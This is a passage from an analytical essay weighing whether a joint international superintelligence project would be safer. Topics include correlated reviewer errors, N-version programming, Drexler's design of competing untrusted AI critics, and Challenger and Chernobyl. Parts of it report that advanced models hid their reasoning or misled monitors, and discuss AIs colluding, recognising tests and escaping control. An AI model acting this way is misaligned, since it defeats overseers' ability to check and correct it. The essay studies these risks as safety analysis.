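| Finding a better algorithm or a method of alignment | Best-shot | Somebody is more likely to find it |
| Noticing a dangerous fault | Best-shot, if the project acts on one member's warning | Somebody is more likely to notice, unless they share a blind spot |
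| Keeping the model weights secret | Weakest-link, if every member holds a copy | There are more places to steal them from |
| Controlling AI agents at every site that runs them | Weakest-link | There are more places for a fatal lapse |

Only one member has to discover how to run a superintelligence safely, but every site that runs the system has to apply the method properly. Sharing knowledge can therefore make each member safer while adding members makes the project more dangerous.

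How the project is organised can change what kind of task it is. If one site holds the weights and does all the dangerous work, the other members' carelessness matters much less. This is possible in a merger, but not in a consortium that gives every member a copy of a base model. But partners with less access find it harder to check what the central site is doing.

Members may also neglect the work that gains the most from pooling. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) describes experiments in which people shirked least in weakest-link tasks and most in best-shot tasks. Anyone who does less than the others in a weakest-link task lowers the result for everyone, including themselves, but in a best-shot task people can wait for somebody else to succeed. Alignment research could suffer from this if each member assumes another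 has better researchers. In Varian's model, the wrong member can also end up doing the work, because the one that cares most does it even if another could do it more easily.

Penalties also have to suit the task. For weakest-link tasks, Varian recommends setting a standard of care and making members pay for a failure only if they fell below it. Compensating victims regardless of fault would give them less reason to take care themselves. But a catastrophe might leave nobody to collect the payment, so a superintelligence project would have to inspect its members' precautions beforehand and penalise members for falling below the standard, even without a failure.

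### What members gain by checking one another

The main reason to expect a coalition to be safer than its members is that they can catch each other's mistakes. Suppose five reviewers each find 70% of the dangerous faults in a system. If they miss faults independently, only 0.24% of the faults will get past all five. But if none of them knows how to recognize a tenth of the faults, about 10% will get past them, roughly forty times as many. Adding more reviewers with the same training would barely change this figure.

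Acting on every warning also delays safe work. If each reviewer objects to 10% of safe steps, and the project halts whenever anyone objects, it will halt at 41% of safe steps. A project without rivals can tolerate more of these false alarms than one in a race.

Many coalitions would make some decisions by majority vote. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, if voters choose between two answers, make their mistakes independently, and are each more likely than not to be right, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer. Five members who are each right 60% of the time will reach the right answer 68% of the time, and 101 such members will do so about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, five members will be right 32% of the time, which is worse than one member deciding alone, and 101 members will be right about 2% of the time.

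Competent people can be wrong more than half the time when the evidence is misleading. If an AI model behaves better during tests than it does afterwards, careful reviewers may be more likely than not to approve it. A good average record doesn't rule this out. Suppose each member is right about 70% of ordinary questions but only 20% of deceptive ones, and a fifth of the questions are deceptive. Each member is right 60% of the time overall, but on the deceptive questions a majority vote of five members is right only 6% of the time, and a larger group would do even worse. So it matters whether the members have been right about this kind of question before, and nobody has a record of judging superintelligences.

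### Whether separate teams make separate mistakes

Some software engineers had a similar hope in the 1970s when they proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, two of them will hardly ever fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this in the 1980s. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that would decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it faced a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 of the tests, and in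 two tests eight failed at once. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

The shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined occurred at both universities, so the students hadn't just learned the same bad habits from the same teachers. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a line. The programmer with the most experience in this kind of work made several of the same mistakes as the rest. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places even without any contact. That would be bad for a coalition, since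 all its members face the same problem.

The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson didn't conclude that N-version programming was useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. It used five systems, 23 underlying models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. They calculated the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, and the two aren't always the same.

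Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. The improvement came mostly from outvoting the worst programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, but no group of three failed more than 419 times. Those 419 failures remained because too many programs shared them. If the same holds for developers, a coalition should protect its members from an unusually reckless partner much better than from a mistake the whole field is making.

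Disagreement can also be useful when there is a safe way to respond to it. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed. A superintelligence project might pause whenever two members' safety assessments differed, but this would not catch an error that both assessments shared.

### AI reviewers and shared suppliers

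AI models will probably do much of the checking inside a joint project, and the evidence so far suggests that their opinions wouldn't be fully independent even if the models came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a second set, which covered more models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but more accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

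Some of this agreement may come from questions whose official answer is wrong, since good models would then be marked wrong together. But Kim and colleagues also found that when one model graded others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It often overrated models from its own company the most.

Forecasting shows a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions on 568 questions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three competing companies. Their errors correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 perfectly matched ones. Human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. If three forecasters make errors of similar size that correlate at 0.77, averaging their forecasts reduces the mean squared error by only about 15%, compared with two-thirds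 if their errors were independent.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than the group's best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. If the models' errors had been independent, 15 models that were each right only 70% of the time would have produced a vote that was right about 95% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a vote couldn't identify which one. A coalition would have the same difficulty if one member's safety team were right and the others outvoted it.

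Answering exam questions and making forecasts are very different from finding a hidden danger in a new AI system, and some of the models in these comparisons are old. Developers might also be able to deliberately make their models more different from each other. Until somebody shows that this works, an assessor shouldn't count approval by five companies' models as five independent opinions.

Companies with different staff and models may still depend on the same outsiders. In 2026, tests by one contractor, Irregular, went wrong for more than one AI developer. An assessor who compared only the developers could have missed that they shared a contractor. The members of a proposed coalition should therefore list the testing firms, cloud providers, security software and benchmarks that they share. A merged company may increase this dependence by choosing one supplier for everything, although it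 could also keep a second testing firm with its own methods.

### How extra safeguards can backfire

Even when reviewers have different blind spots, their presence can change how everyone behaves. After the September 2001 terrorist attacks, American officials hurried to put more guards around nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this might make the sites less secure. A larger guard force is more likely to include someone working for the attackers. Guards may also leave the hard work to their colleagues, which Sagan called social shirking, and managers who feel well protected may take bigger risks.

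Institutional Investor gives another of Sagan's examples, an aircraft with two additional engines. The extra engines make it less likely that every engine will stop, but they double the number that could explode and bring the aircraft down. Safety equipment has caused real accidents too. In 1966 a nuclear reactor in Michigan came close to a meltdown after pieces of zirconium, installed as a safety feature, broke loose and blocked the flow of coolant.

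A joint project could have all of these problems. Five companies might approve a training run after each skimmed the documents, assuming the other four were reading them carefully. The project's managers might then rely on those approvals to attempt a more dangerous run than any one company would have dared to. More members also mean more people who could sabotage the work from inside. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) showed mathematically that free riding alone can make a system with more backups less reliable.

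How serious this is depends on how much people shirk, and *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) pointed out that there was no public data on it. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards' chances of stopping an attack are independent, two guards stop 84% of attacks, four stop 76%, and six stop none. Bunn thought it more plausible that each new guard would reduce the others' effectiveness by a percentage of what remained. If that reduction is 15%, five guards stop about 92% of attacks, and if it is 5%, they stop 99%.

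Larger groups also have some advantages. Guards who might run from a fight they expect to lose may stay if they have enough colleagues to win it. A traitor who would be a serious problem in a group of five guards may not be in a group of twenty. A larger force can require two people to be present wherever one traitor could cause a disaster, as the handlers of nuclear weapons do. A joint project could copy this rule by requiring staff from different members to approve any access to the most dangerous systems. It could reduce shirking by giving each reviewer a separate part of the system and recording who approved it.

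Bunn also proposed using mock attacks to test how well guards perform. A joint project could similarly plant known faults in a harmless model and record which reviewers missed them. If they all missed the same faults, the project would know it needed different reviewers rather than more of them. This exercise couldn't show that the remaining risk was tiny. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence where failures must be extremely rare. Testers also couldn't plant a fault that nobody had thought of.

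### Building a trustworthy whole from untrusted AI

The researcher Eric Drexler is more optimistic. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, published on AI Prospects, he argues that people can use superintelligent abilities safely without first making a superintelligent system they trust. He would divide the work so that no single system needs to control the whole process. Some AI models would compete to propose plans, and others would compete to find problems with them. People would choose a plan, specialised AI agents would carry it out in small steps, and other systems would monitor the results.

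Drexler argues that developers can make it very hard for these systems to conspire against the people who use them. Developers can use many systems with different histories and opposing objectives, restrict communication between them, and give each one only the information its task requires. They can also use fixed models that don't remember earlier decisions, so that the systems can't build up cooperation over time. If any one critic can expose a deceptive plan, a conspiracy fails unless every critic joins it.

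Drexler assumes that developers can control what information each system receives during its development and use, and that they can make the systems different enough. Companies with separate models could supply some of this variety. A merged project would tend to destroy it by training one model on everyone's data and using copies throughout. Sponsors of a joint project who rely on Drexler's argument should explain how they will keep separate lines of models for the critics, and whether they will pay for them.

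A larger difficulty is that systems can fail together without conspiring. Knight and Leveson's students made overlapping mistakes even though their communication was restricted. Drexler's design protects well against deception by a few systems, but it needs at least one critic that can detect the fault and people who can recognise that this critic is right. Among the 15 models, the right answer was nearly always present but often lost the vote, which shows that recognising it can be hard even without deception.

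Drexler doesn't claim his design would remove every danger. People who use AI might be incompetent, irresponsible or malicious, so he thinks the world would need strong defences even if developers could guarantee that a superintelligent system would behave well. He also considers progress in alignment extremely important, partly because better-aligned systems would be more useful for building those defences.

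### A collective of human-level minds

Superintelligence can be a collection of systems, so developers might reach it without making any single mind smarter than a clever person. *The IABIED statement is not literally true*, a post by an employee of the European AI Office, makes this argument against Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book title IABIED abbreviates. The post begins with software copies of the brains of the writer's cleverest and kindest friends. Billions of copies, running at a hundred times human speed, could do centuries of research within a few years and would probably surpass humanity in science, economics and war. Yet the writer thinks they probably wouldn't kill everyone, since the originals wouldn't.

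The writer adds precautions in case the copies' values change. The collective would switch off each copy after twenty years of subjective experience. Most copies would be less than a year old, and therefore still close to the original person. A young copy would watch over each older one.

The next step in the argument is to replace the copied friends with AI systems that are about as capable and decent. No individual system could take over the world, so its developers could test it, catch misbehaviour and retrain it before making billions of copies. This is the best version of the idea that limited minds can add up to a superhuman one. The claim about capability is fairly convincing, because large organisations already do things that none of their employees could do alone.

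The claim about safety needs more assumptions. Methods like today's would have to produce AI that stays as reasonable as a decent person for years at a time, which the writer calls perhaps the most contentious step. Good behaviour in one system would have to carry over to a society of billions. When some copies went wrong, enough of the others would have to notice, but copies of one model are about the least independent reviewers possible. The writer suggests giving them slightly different filters and paraphrasing software, so that an input that corrupts one copy won't corrupt them all. This might stop harmful behaviour from spreading, but it wouldn't correct a false belief that every copy started with.

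A commenter objected that a civilisation of human-level systems is quite different from one such system, and might build a far more powerful and badly misaligned AI, just as humans seem likely to. The writer conceded that the plan would be "deeply irresponsible", with a worryingly high chance of extinction, and claimed only that its chance of failure is below 90%. The writer also predicted that developers with such a collective probably wouldn't be content to wait for its discoveries, and would try to build faster and smarter minds, which would probably be more unified and more dangerous.

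## Ask whether any member knows how to make a superintelligence safe

Partners can catch a careless developer's mistakes, but they can't teach it something that none of them knows. Yudkowsky and Soares base their case against an international project on this point, which is why they compare developers to alchemists, who can't make gold however well they cooperate.

The comparison to alchemists is about missing knowledge and doesn't imply that the task is impossible. Physicists eventually made gold from other elements, using nuclear reactions that the alchemists knew nothing about. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

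Set out in full, the argument against a joint project has four premises:

1. Nobody knows how to build a superintelligence safely.
2. Pooling the developers' people and computers won't supply the knowledge before they build.
3. Building without that knowledge will almost certainly end in disaster.
4. A joint project would sooner or later build anyway.

If all four are true, then a world that has already banned everyone else from building is safer without the project.

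Few developers claim to know how to make a superintelligence safe, though some, like Amodei, believe they can work it out along the way. Whether pooling their knowledge would help depends on how close they are to a solution. Five developers who each have a 60% chance of solving a problem will very probably solve it between them. If each has a 1% chance, the five together have at most about 5%, and less if they all start from the same wrong theory. But a project that lasted thirty years might discover things that no member knew at the start. So the claim that pooling won't help much is far stronger against a project that plans to build within a few years than against one that is willing to wait decades.

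The most disputed premise is that building a superintelligence would almost certainly end in disaster. A commenter on *The IABIED statement is not literally true* split the book's argument into three claims and thought any one of them would be enough for disaster. The first is that no alignment plan works even on paper. The second is that if one did, it would probably fail on the first attempt that mattered, much as a new kind of rocket engine tends to blow up in its first full-scale test however carefully the engineers tested the parts. The third is that developers won't be careful anyway, because they are racing.

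A joint project protected by a ban deals with only the last of the three. The post's writer complains that the book doesn't separate a problem that is nearly impossible to solve from one that is nearly impossible to solve while staying ahead of a competitor. If the difficulty comes mostly from hurry, a merger could remove a lot of it. Another commenter put the chance that everyone dies at about 50% if anyone builds a superintelligence with something like current techniques. The commenter's estimate was perhaps 75% for a lab in a great hurry and 25% for a careful international project with time to apply the best existing methods but not to invent fundamentally new ones. These are one reader's guesses, but the alchemist comparison leaves out the position they describe, that a joint project would remove most of the danger and still have a one-in-four chance of killing everyone.

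The underlying disagreement is about how much developers can learn by testing and retraining systems that are too weak to hide bad intentions. A commenter on the same post suggested Yudkowsky and Soares might answer that repeated correction could produce an AI that is good at hiding bad intentions before it produces one that has none. Developers would see clean test results in either case.

The argument assumes that the project would build a superintelligence anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares expect its leaders to find it very hard to keep refusing research proposals for decades, though they say they are less sure about institutions than about machine intelligence.

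### How much depends on the remaining risk

We can add missing knowledge to Armstrong and colleagues' race model with a variable r, the chance of disaster even when the developers take every precaution they know of. At a safety level of s, the chance of avoiding disaster is s(1 − r), so the total risk is 1 − s(1 − r). In the model's harshest case for five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, each team chooses s = 0.2, which makes the risk 0.8 + 0.2r. A merged team chooses s = 1, which leaves a risk of r.

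| Remaining risk, r | Risk with five rivals | Risk with one merged team | Reduction from merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows r and the value of s comes from a very simple model. Merging makes the chance of avoiding disaster five times as high in every row, raising it from 19% to 95% in the first and from 2% to 10% in the last. In this model, somebody who is certain that the only alternative is a race should therefore want the merger whatever r is.

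r matters more when the alternative is not to build, because the risk from superintelligence is then zero. A person who puts r at 0.05 might accept that risk for the sake of cures and wealth, while a person who puts it at 0.9 would not. Both could agree completely about the evils of racing and the benefits of cooperation. Much of the dispute over joint projects is really a dispute over r, and proposals that describe voting rules and profit shares in detail may never give a figure for it.

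### What developers had found by late 2026

No experiment can measure r, because nobody has a superintelligence to test. The evidence comes from weaker systems, and the companies that build those systems produce most of it.

One of the main ways to supervise a model is to read the reasoning it writes out before it answers. NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'* reports that, according to people familiar with internal tests at Anthropic and OpenAI, some advanced models have shown signs of hiding their reasoning or giving misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. The claim comes from an Axios report by Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which drew on more than two dozen sources. Both companies have unreleased models much more capable than the ones they sell, and some of the researchers doubt that development should continue.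 One said that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, and that many existing safety schemes would then stop working.

Employees who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues, and outsiders can't inspect the tests. But an Anthropic spokesperson conceded to Axios that a model isn't safe just because the company keeps it in-house. This matters for any joint project whose safety plan is mainly not to release what it builds. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*, Anthropic's stock-market prospectus also lists "existential risks to humanity" among its risk factors. This is weaker evidence, since companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of.

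Developers also can't predict what their next model will be able to do. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal measurements in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that appeared as the logarithm of perplexity fell. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation at about 0.99, and GPT-4 could usefully reason step by step at about 0.91. Abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics that OpenAI calls transformative appeared below 0.8, and an upgrade to a model at about 0.76 began answering long-standing mathematical questions one after another. Pachocki expects more abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

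Yudkowsky responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). The measure covers only the first stage of training, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of how the company measured it. Neither fault makes it easier for a developer to know what to guard against. An assessor could ask each member to write down, before its next large training run, what it expects the model to be able to do and how it expects the model to misbehave. A member that understands its systems well should predict more accurately.

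Many developers hope that AI will do much of the alignment research. Pachocki thinks it will help, but probably not as quickly as AI could improve pre-training, where he thinks an avalanche of advances could begin as soon as 2027. He also expects alignment audits to become less reliable as models get better at recognizing tests. If he is right, r could rise even while alignment research makes steady progress, because the systems to be aligned would be changing faster.

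The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has a deeper objection. *The IABIED statement is not literally true* describes it this way: an AI that is confused about its own goals can't solve alignment, while one that understands such things well enough to solve it may examine its own goals and stop being safe. The post calls this dubious. A commenter added that an AI can discover its own factual mistakes, but nothing in the world will correct its values if they are wrong. Another pointed out that language models drift into strange conversations about spirals and the void when they talk to each other for a long time. The post's writer replied that those conversations had no structure, and that fresh copies could join regularly to bring the others back to the subject. A coalition that plans to rely on automated research should test this on current models.

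On 30 November 2026, OpenAI warned that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control. If so, solving alignment would not bring r to zero. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of failing at alignment and, if it succeeds, a 20% chance of a disastrous loss of control. Its remaining risk is 28%. OpenAI didn't explain how a perfectly aligned system would escape human control, and one could object that such a system would help people keep control because they want to. The company is still concerned enough to want limits on how far superintelligence exceeds human abilities. A coalition could adopt such a limit for its own system, but it would have to decide where to set it.

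### The optimists' reading

Amodei believes developers can make the risk of an AI disaster very small if they make the right choices, for example about how carefully they train a model and how closely they look inside it. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice, with fixed odds of disaster. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

An optimist can find support for this in the same events that worry others. Testers noticed the misleading reasoning while the models were still unreleased. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. No particular incident prompted Anthropic to postpone its next model, according to Rojas (2026), *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, and the company is moving more than 100 technical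 employees from capabilities work to projects that include alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to Gangwar (2026), *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

These are good signs that the companies are willing to be careful, but weaker evidence that they have the knowledge they need. Six weeks might be enough to fix a known weakness in a data centre, but probably not to replace a supervision method that stops working when models become smarter than their supervisors.

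Mowshowitz calls Amodei's position the "operational excellence theory of alignment", the view that good work and moderate caution will reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social ones. But he finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic would realise in time if building a superintelligence safely turned out to be impossible. A merger that gave everyone time to work carefully would be very valuable if the theory is right, but if it's wrong, the members could all do excellent work and still fail.

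### Who buys the time and who spends it

The best reply to the alchemist argument is that r can fall. In September 2026 Amodei asked developers to slow down so that risk prevention would have time to keep up. If a ban kept its rivals out, a joint project could go much further and spend ten or twenty years on safety before it built anything dangerous. The loss from waiting might be small by comparison. If each year of delay loses 1% of the value of success and r is 0.5, another year of waiting is worthwhile as long as that year's research lowers r by about half a percentage point.

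But in this scenario the time comes from the ban, and alignment researchers could use the same twenty years without anybody training more powerful models. Supporters of a joint project therefore have to say what it would contribute that a ban and a well-funded research programme would not. Their most plausible answer is experiments. If researchers can learn what they need only by studying systems close to superintelligence, r would stop falling under a complete halt. But the project's experiments are an unnecessary danger if theory and existing models can teach researchers enough.

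Some invented numbers illustrate this trade-off. Suppose r starts at 0.9. A joint project halves it every five years, but its experiments carry a 2% risk of disaster each year. After ten years r is 0.225, and the total risk, including the experiments, is about 37%. Researchers who work under a ban without such experiments take ten years to halve r, so they need twenty years to reach 0.225, but their total risk is then only 22.5%. Now suppose that the ban also has a 2% chance each year of collapsing into a disastrous race. The total risk is then about 48% on either route, because both depend on the ban and the slower researchers need it for twice as long. A fragile ban therefore strengthens the case for a joint project, although it also makes the project riskier.

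Yudkowsky and Soares would shut down research on superintelligence everywhere. They still want humanity to build smarter-than-human AI eventually, and they recommend investing in ways to make adults more intelligent, presumably so that better researchers can work on the problem first. They add that people can support the shutdown without supporting intelligence enhancement.

A commenter on the IABIED post made a similar point about its imagined collective of billions of fast, well-meaning minds. If their work would produce a safe superintelligence, ordinary researchers could do the same work during a pause, only more slowly. With people of today's abilities, though, the pause might have to last for centuries to match the collective's output. Enhancing human intelligence could shorten it, but nobody has raised adult intelligence by anything close to the amount needed.

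### Yudkowsky's checklist

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) lists what an adequate AGI project would need. Yudkowsky wrote it in 2017, before he called for a shutdown. Its remarks about particular companies are out of date, but the list is still useful for judging a coalition. For each dimension, an assessor can ask whether adding another member would help or hurt.

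| Dimension | What counts as adequate | Effect of adding members |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in charge, including the whole board, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is | Hurts if any member can undo a safety measure; helps if members can only block risky steps |
| Research closure | Everyone agrees to keep dangerous ideas secret, and staff see only what they need | Hurts |
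| Operational security | Even a major government would need an unusual effort to steal the code unnoticed | Hurts, unless one well-guarded site holds everything |
| Commitment to the common good | Leaders put avoiding harm to humanity ahead of their own bright ideas | Helps if members restrain each other; hurts if a selfish member gains control |
| Alignment mindset | The technical leader can invent deep new safety measures and has almost unlimited influence | Helps find such a person; makes it harder to give that person authority |
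| Resources | The project is two years ahead of everyone else | Helps, unless bad management wastes them |

Yudkowsky warned that if one project screens its staff thoroughly and the other only asks them to sign confidentiality agreements, the merged project will have unscreened staff. He thought this could be fatal because he expected that, for at least a year, the project's AI would be unable to protect the world, but a thief could remove its safeguards and use it to destroy the world. He was also sceptical of coalitions that balance good leaders against bad ones, which he called fragile.

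He considered alignment mindset the hardest requirement, because he knew of no instructions that would teach it. Ordinarily cautious people may be unable to recognise someone who sees deeper problems, so a board of several members could easily appoint the wrong person or outvote the right one. He also doubted that a brilliant programmer could succeed by following a written plan, because some of its ideas would be wrong and somebody would have to notice before they caused a disaster. A consortium that shared only its safety papers would therefore fail this test.

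Yudkowsky thought almost nobody met the checklist's standard except himself and possibly the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Outsiders can't do much with a standard that only he can judge, but they can check some of what he asked for. They can check whether the project has written down the assumptions behind its safety plan and whether someone monitors that those assumptions remain true. They can also ask whether anyone on its staff has ever found a flaw that no patch could fix and, if so, whether the project changed its design or just added another patch.

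Merging would mainly increase the members' resources, which would help them reach superintelligence whether or not they knew how to make it safe. As an extreme case, Yudkowsky imagined a single global project with far more computing power than anyone else, no rivals and ten or more extra years to work on alignment. He thought a more competent civilisation would do it that way. But he called the idea "unrealistic" and advised people not to attempt it, partly because he expected any real version to become one more dangerous competitor. He also feared that its commanders, if they got an aligned superintelligence, could do something with it that was worse than extinction.

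## Decide who can stop the project

A ban could give a joint project decades to learn how to build superintelligence safely, but only if its leaders kept refusing to build it in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they would. On the *If Anyone Builds It* website, they describe the leaders they expect as officials who think approving research is part of their job, want the medical advances to keep coming, or worry about how it would look to say no to so many bright optimists. The project's rules might allow them to back off from dangerous research, but the leaders would have to reject thousands of proposals without exception while the scientists promised them enormous wealth and a cure for cancer.

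Even strong, sensible leaders could give in. An organisation founded to build something attracts people who want to build it. Nobody can point to the disaster that a refusal prevented, though everyone can see the good results of an experiment that went ahead. Refusals are also easier to undo than approvals, because scientists can revise a rejected proposal and submit it again next year, but nobody can recall a superintelligence that has escaped.

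### How small errors add up

If a board wrongly approves 1% of the dangerous proposals it sees, and its errors are independent, then it has a 63% chance of approving at least one dangerous proposal out of 100 (1 − 0.99^100). With 1,000 dangerous proposals, a mistake is almost certain. To keep the chance of any mistake to 5%, the board could wrongly approve at most about one in 2,000 if it saw 100 dangerous proposals, or one in 20,000 if it saw 1,000.

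Resubmitting a proposal has a similar effect. If a board rejects a dangerous proposal 90% of the time and the scientists submit it every year for ten years, it has a 65% chance of eventually passing.

These figures could be too pessimistic. Many dangerous proposals would do no lasting harm, and if only one in ten would end in catastrophe, the 63% falls to about 10%. If the board's mistakes all came from the same blind spot, it would also be less likely to make any, although if it made one it might make many. The leaders can reduce the risk by making fewer decisions. If they rule out a whole class of experiments, they don't have to judge each one, but this won't help if they then consider a hundred requests for exceptions.

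### Challenger and Chernobyl

Yudkowsky and Soares support their prediction with two disasters from 1986. They say that NASA had delayed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger three times, and that the operators of the Chernobyl nuclear plant had aborted their safety test three times. Another delay would have been embarrassing, so both groups went ahead. They conclude that people seem to tolerate three delays at most.

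Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch because the seals in a joint of one of its booster rockets failed. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces the problem back several years. In July 1985, after engineers found damage to a backup seal, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA, placed a constraint on further launches. He then waived it himself for six launches in a row. The senior managers who approved Challenger's launch didn't know about the constraint or the waivers, and the papers certifying that the shuttle was ready didn't mention the seals. The Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that these managers would have launched if they had known all the facts.

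According to the Rogers Commission, NASA and the booster manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, failed to recognise the fault, then failed to fix it, and then treated it as an acceptable risk. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* mainly discusses a book on the launch by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who called this drift the normalisation of deviance. Each time a shuttle returned with damaged seals, the damage seemed more normal. Vaughan thought the managers were mostly following their organisation's rules, which is more worrying for a new project than if they had been breaking them.

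On the afternoon before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature would be about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest seals on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and Robert Lund, the company's head of engineering, recommended not launching below that. George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol's managers then took thirty minutes to confer. Two engineers kept objecting, and according to one of them, Roger Boisjoly, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. A senior manager then asked Lund to think like a manager instead of an engineer, and Lund changed his mind. He later testified that Thiokol normally had to show that its rocket was ready, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready".

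It is hard to say how much the earlier delays mattered. Boisjoly felt the managers were under a lot of pressure to launch. But NASA had called off a launch because of crosswinds only the day before, so its managers could still accept a delay for a familiar hazard. Commission investigators also asked about Mulloy's remark that NASA wouldn't be able to launch until April. He may have been more worried about a temperature limit that would ground the shuttle for months than about the embarrassment of another night's delay.

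The Chernobyl operators wanted to know whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps for a while after its steam supply stopped. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which includes a Soviet commission's findings, reports that staff carried out tests in 1982, 1984 and 1985. In 1982 the turbine couldn't supply suitable electricity for long enough, so the later tests used modified equipment. This account contradicts the claim that the operators had aborted the test three times, though a Soviet record in the National Security Archive describes the earlier tests as "never completed". Either way, the plant had wanted a successful result for four years. That could have made people impatient, but it is different from losing patience after stopping three times because of danger.

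One delay did contribute to the accident, partly through its physical effect on the reactor. On 25 April the controller of the Kiev electricity grid asked the plant to postpone the test, and the reactor ran for another nine hours at about half power. This, and a later drop in power almost to zero, left the reactor very hard to control. The test plan called for at least 700 megawatts, but the operators could manage only 200. The IAEA's advisers wrote that the staff "did not stop and think" but changed the test on the spot. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Blame Rushed Testing at Chernobyl* (1986) described a Soviet summary that blamed operators for rushing to finish. The IAEA's advisers later decided that the Soviet account had put too much blame on the operators and too little on the reactor's design.

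The number three is probably a coincidence. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that the Rogers Commission counted four delays for Challenger, made up of three postponements and one cancelled launch attempt. They left out a postponement from the previous month because another mission had caused it. The count for Chernobyl is three only if you count tests that people actually ran. Two disasters also can't show how people usually behave after three delays, because nobody has counted the launches and tests that managers cancelled after the third delay or carried out safely after the fifth.

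A better-supported lesson is that people get used to a known fault. Soviet engineers discovered in 1983 that inserting a reactor's shutdown rods could briefly increase its power. The chief designer told other plants and promised changes but didn't make them, apparently because many people believed the dangerous conditions would never arise.

### What two national programmes show about a joint one

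No competitor was about to launch a shuttle or test a turbine, so in this respect the two cases are more like a project protected by a ban than a race. The managers still had schedules to keep and results to deliver.

Both were national programmes, though, and foreign partners might have behaved differently. Thiokol was almost a partner with a veto, since Hardy wouldn't launch against its advice. But NASA was its customer, and Thiokol was used to satisfying NASA's questions. A government that pays its own way might be harder to persuade, but a junior member that depends on the project for access to AI could easily behave as Thiokol did.

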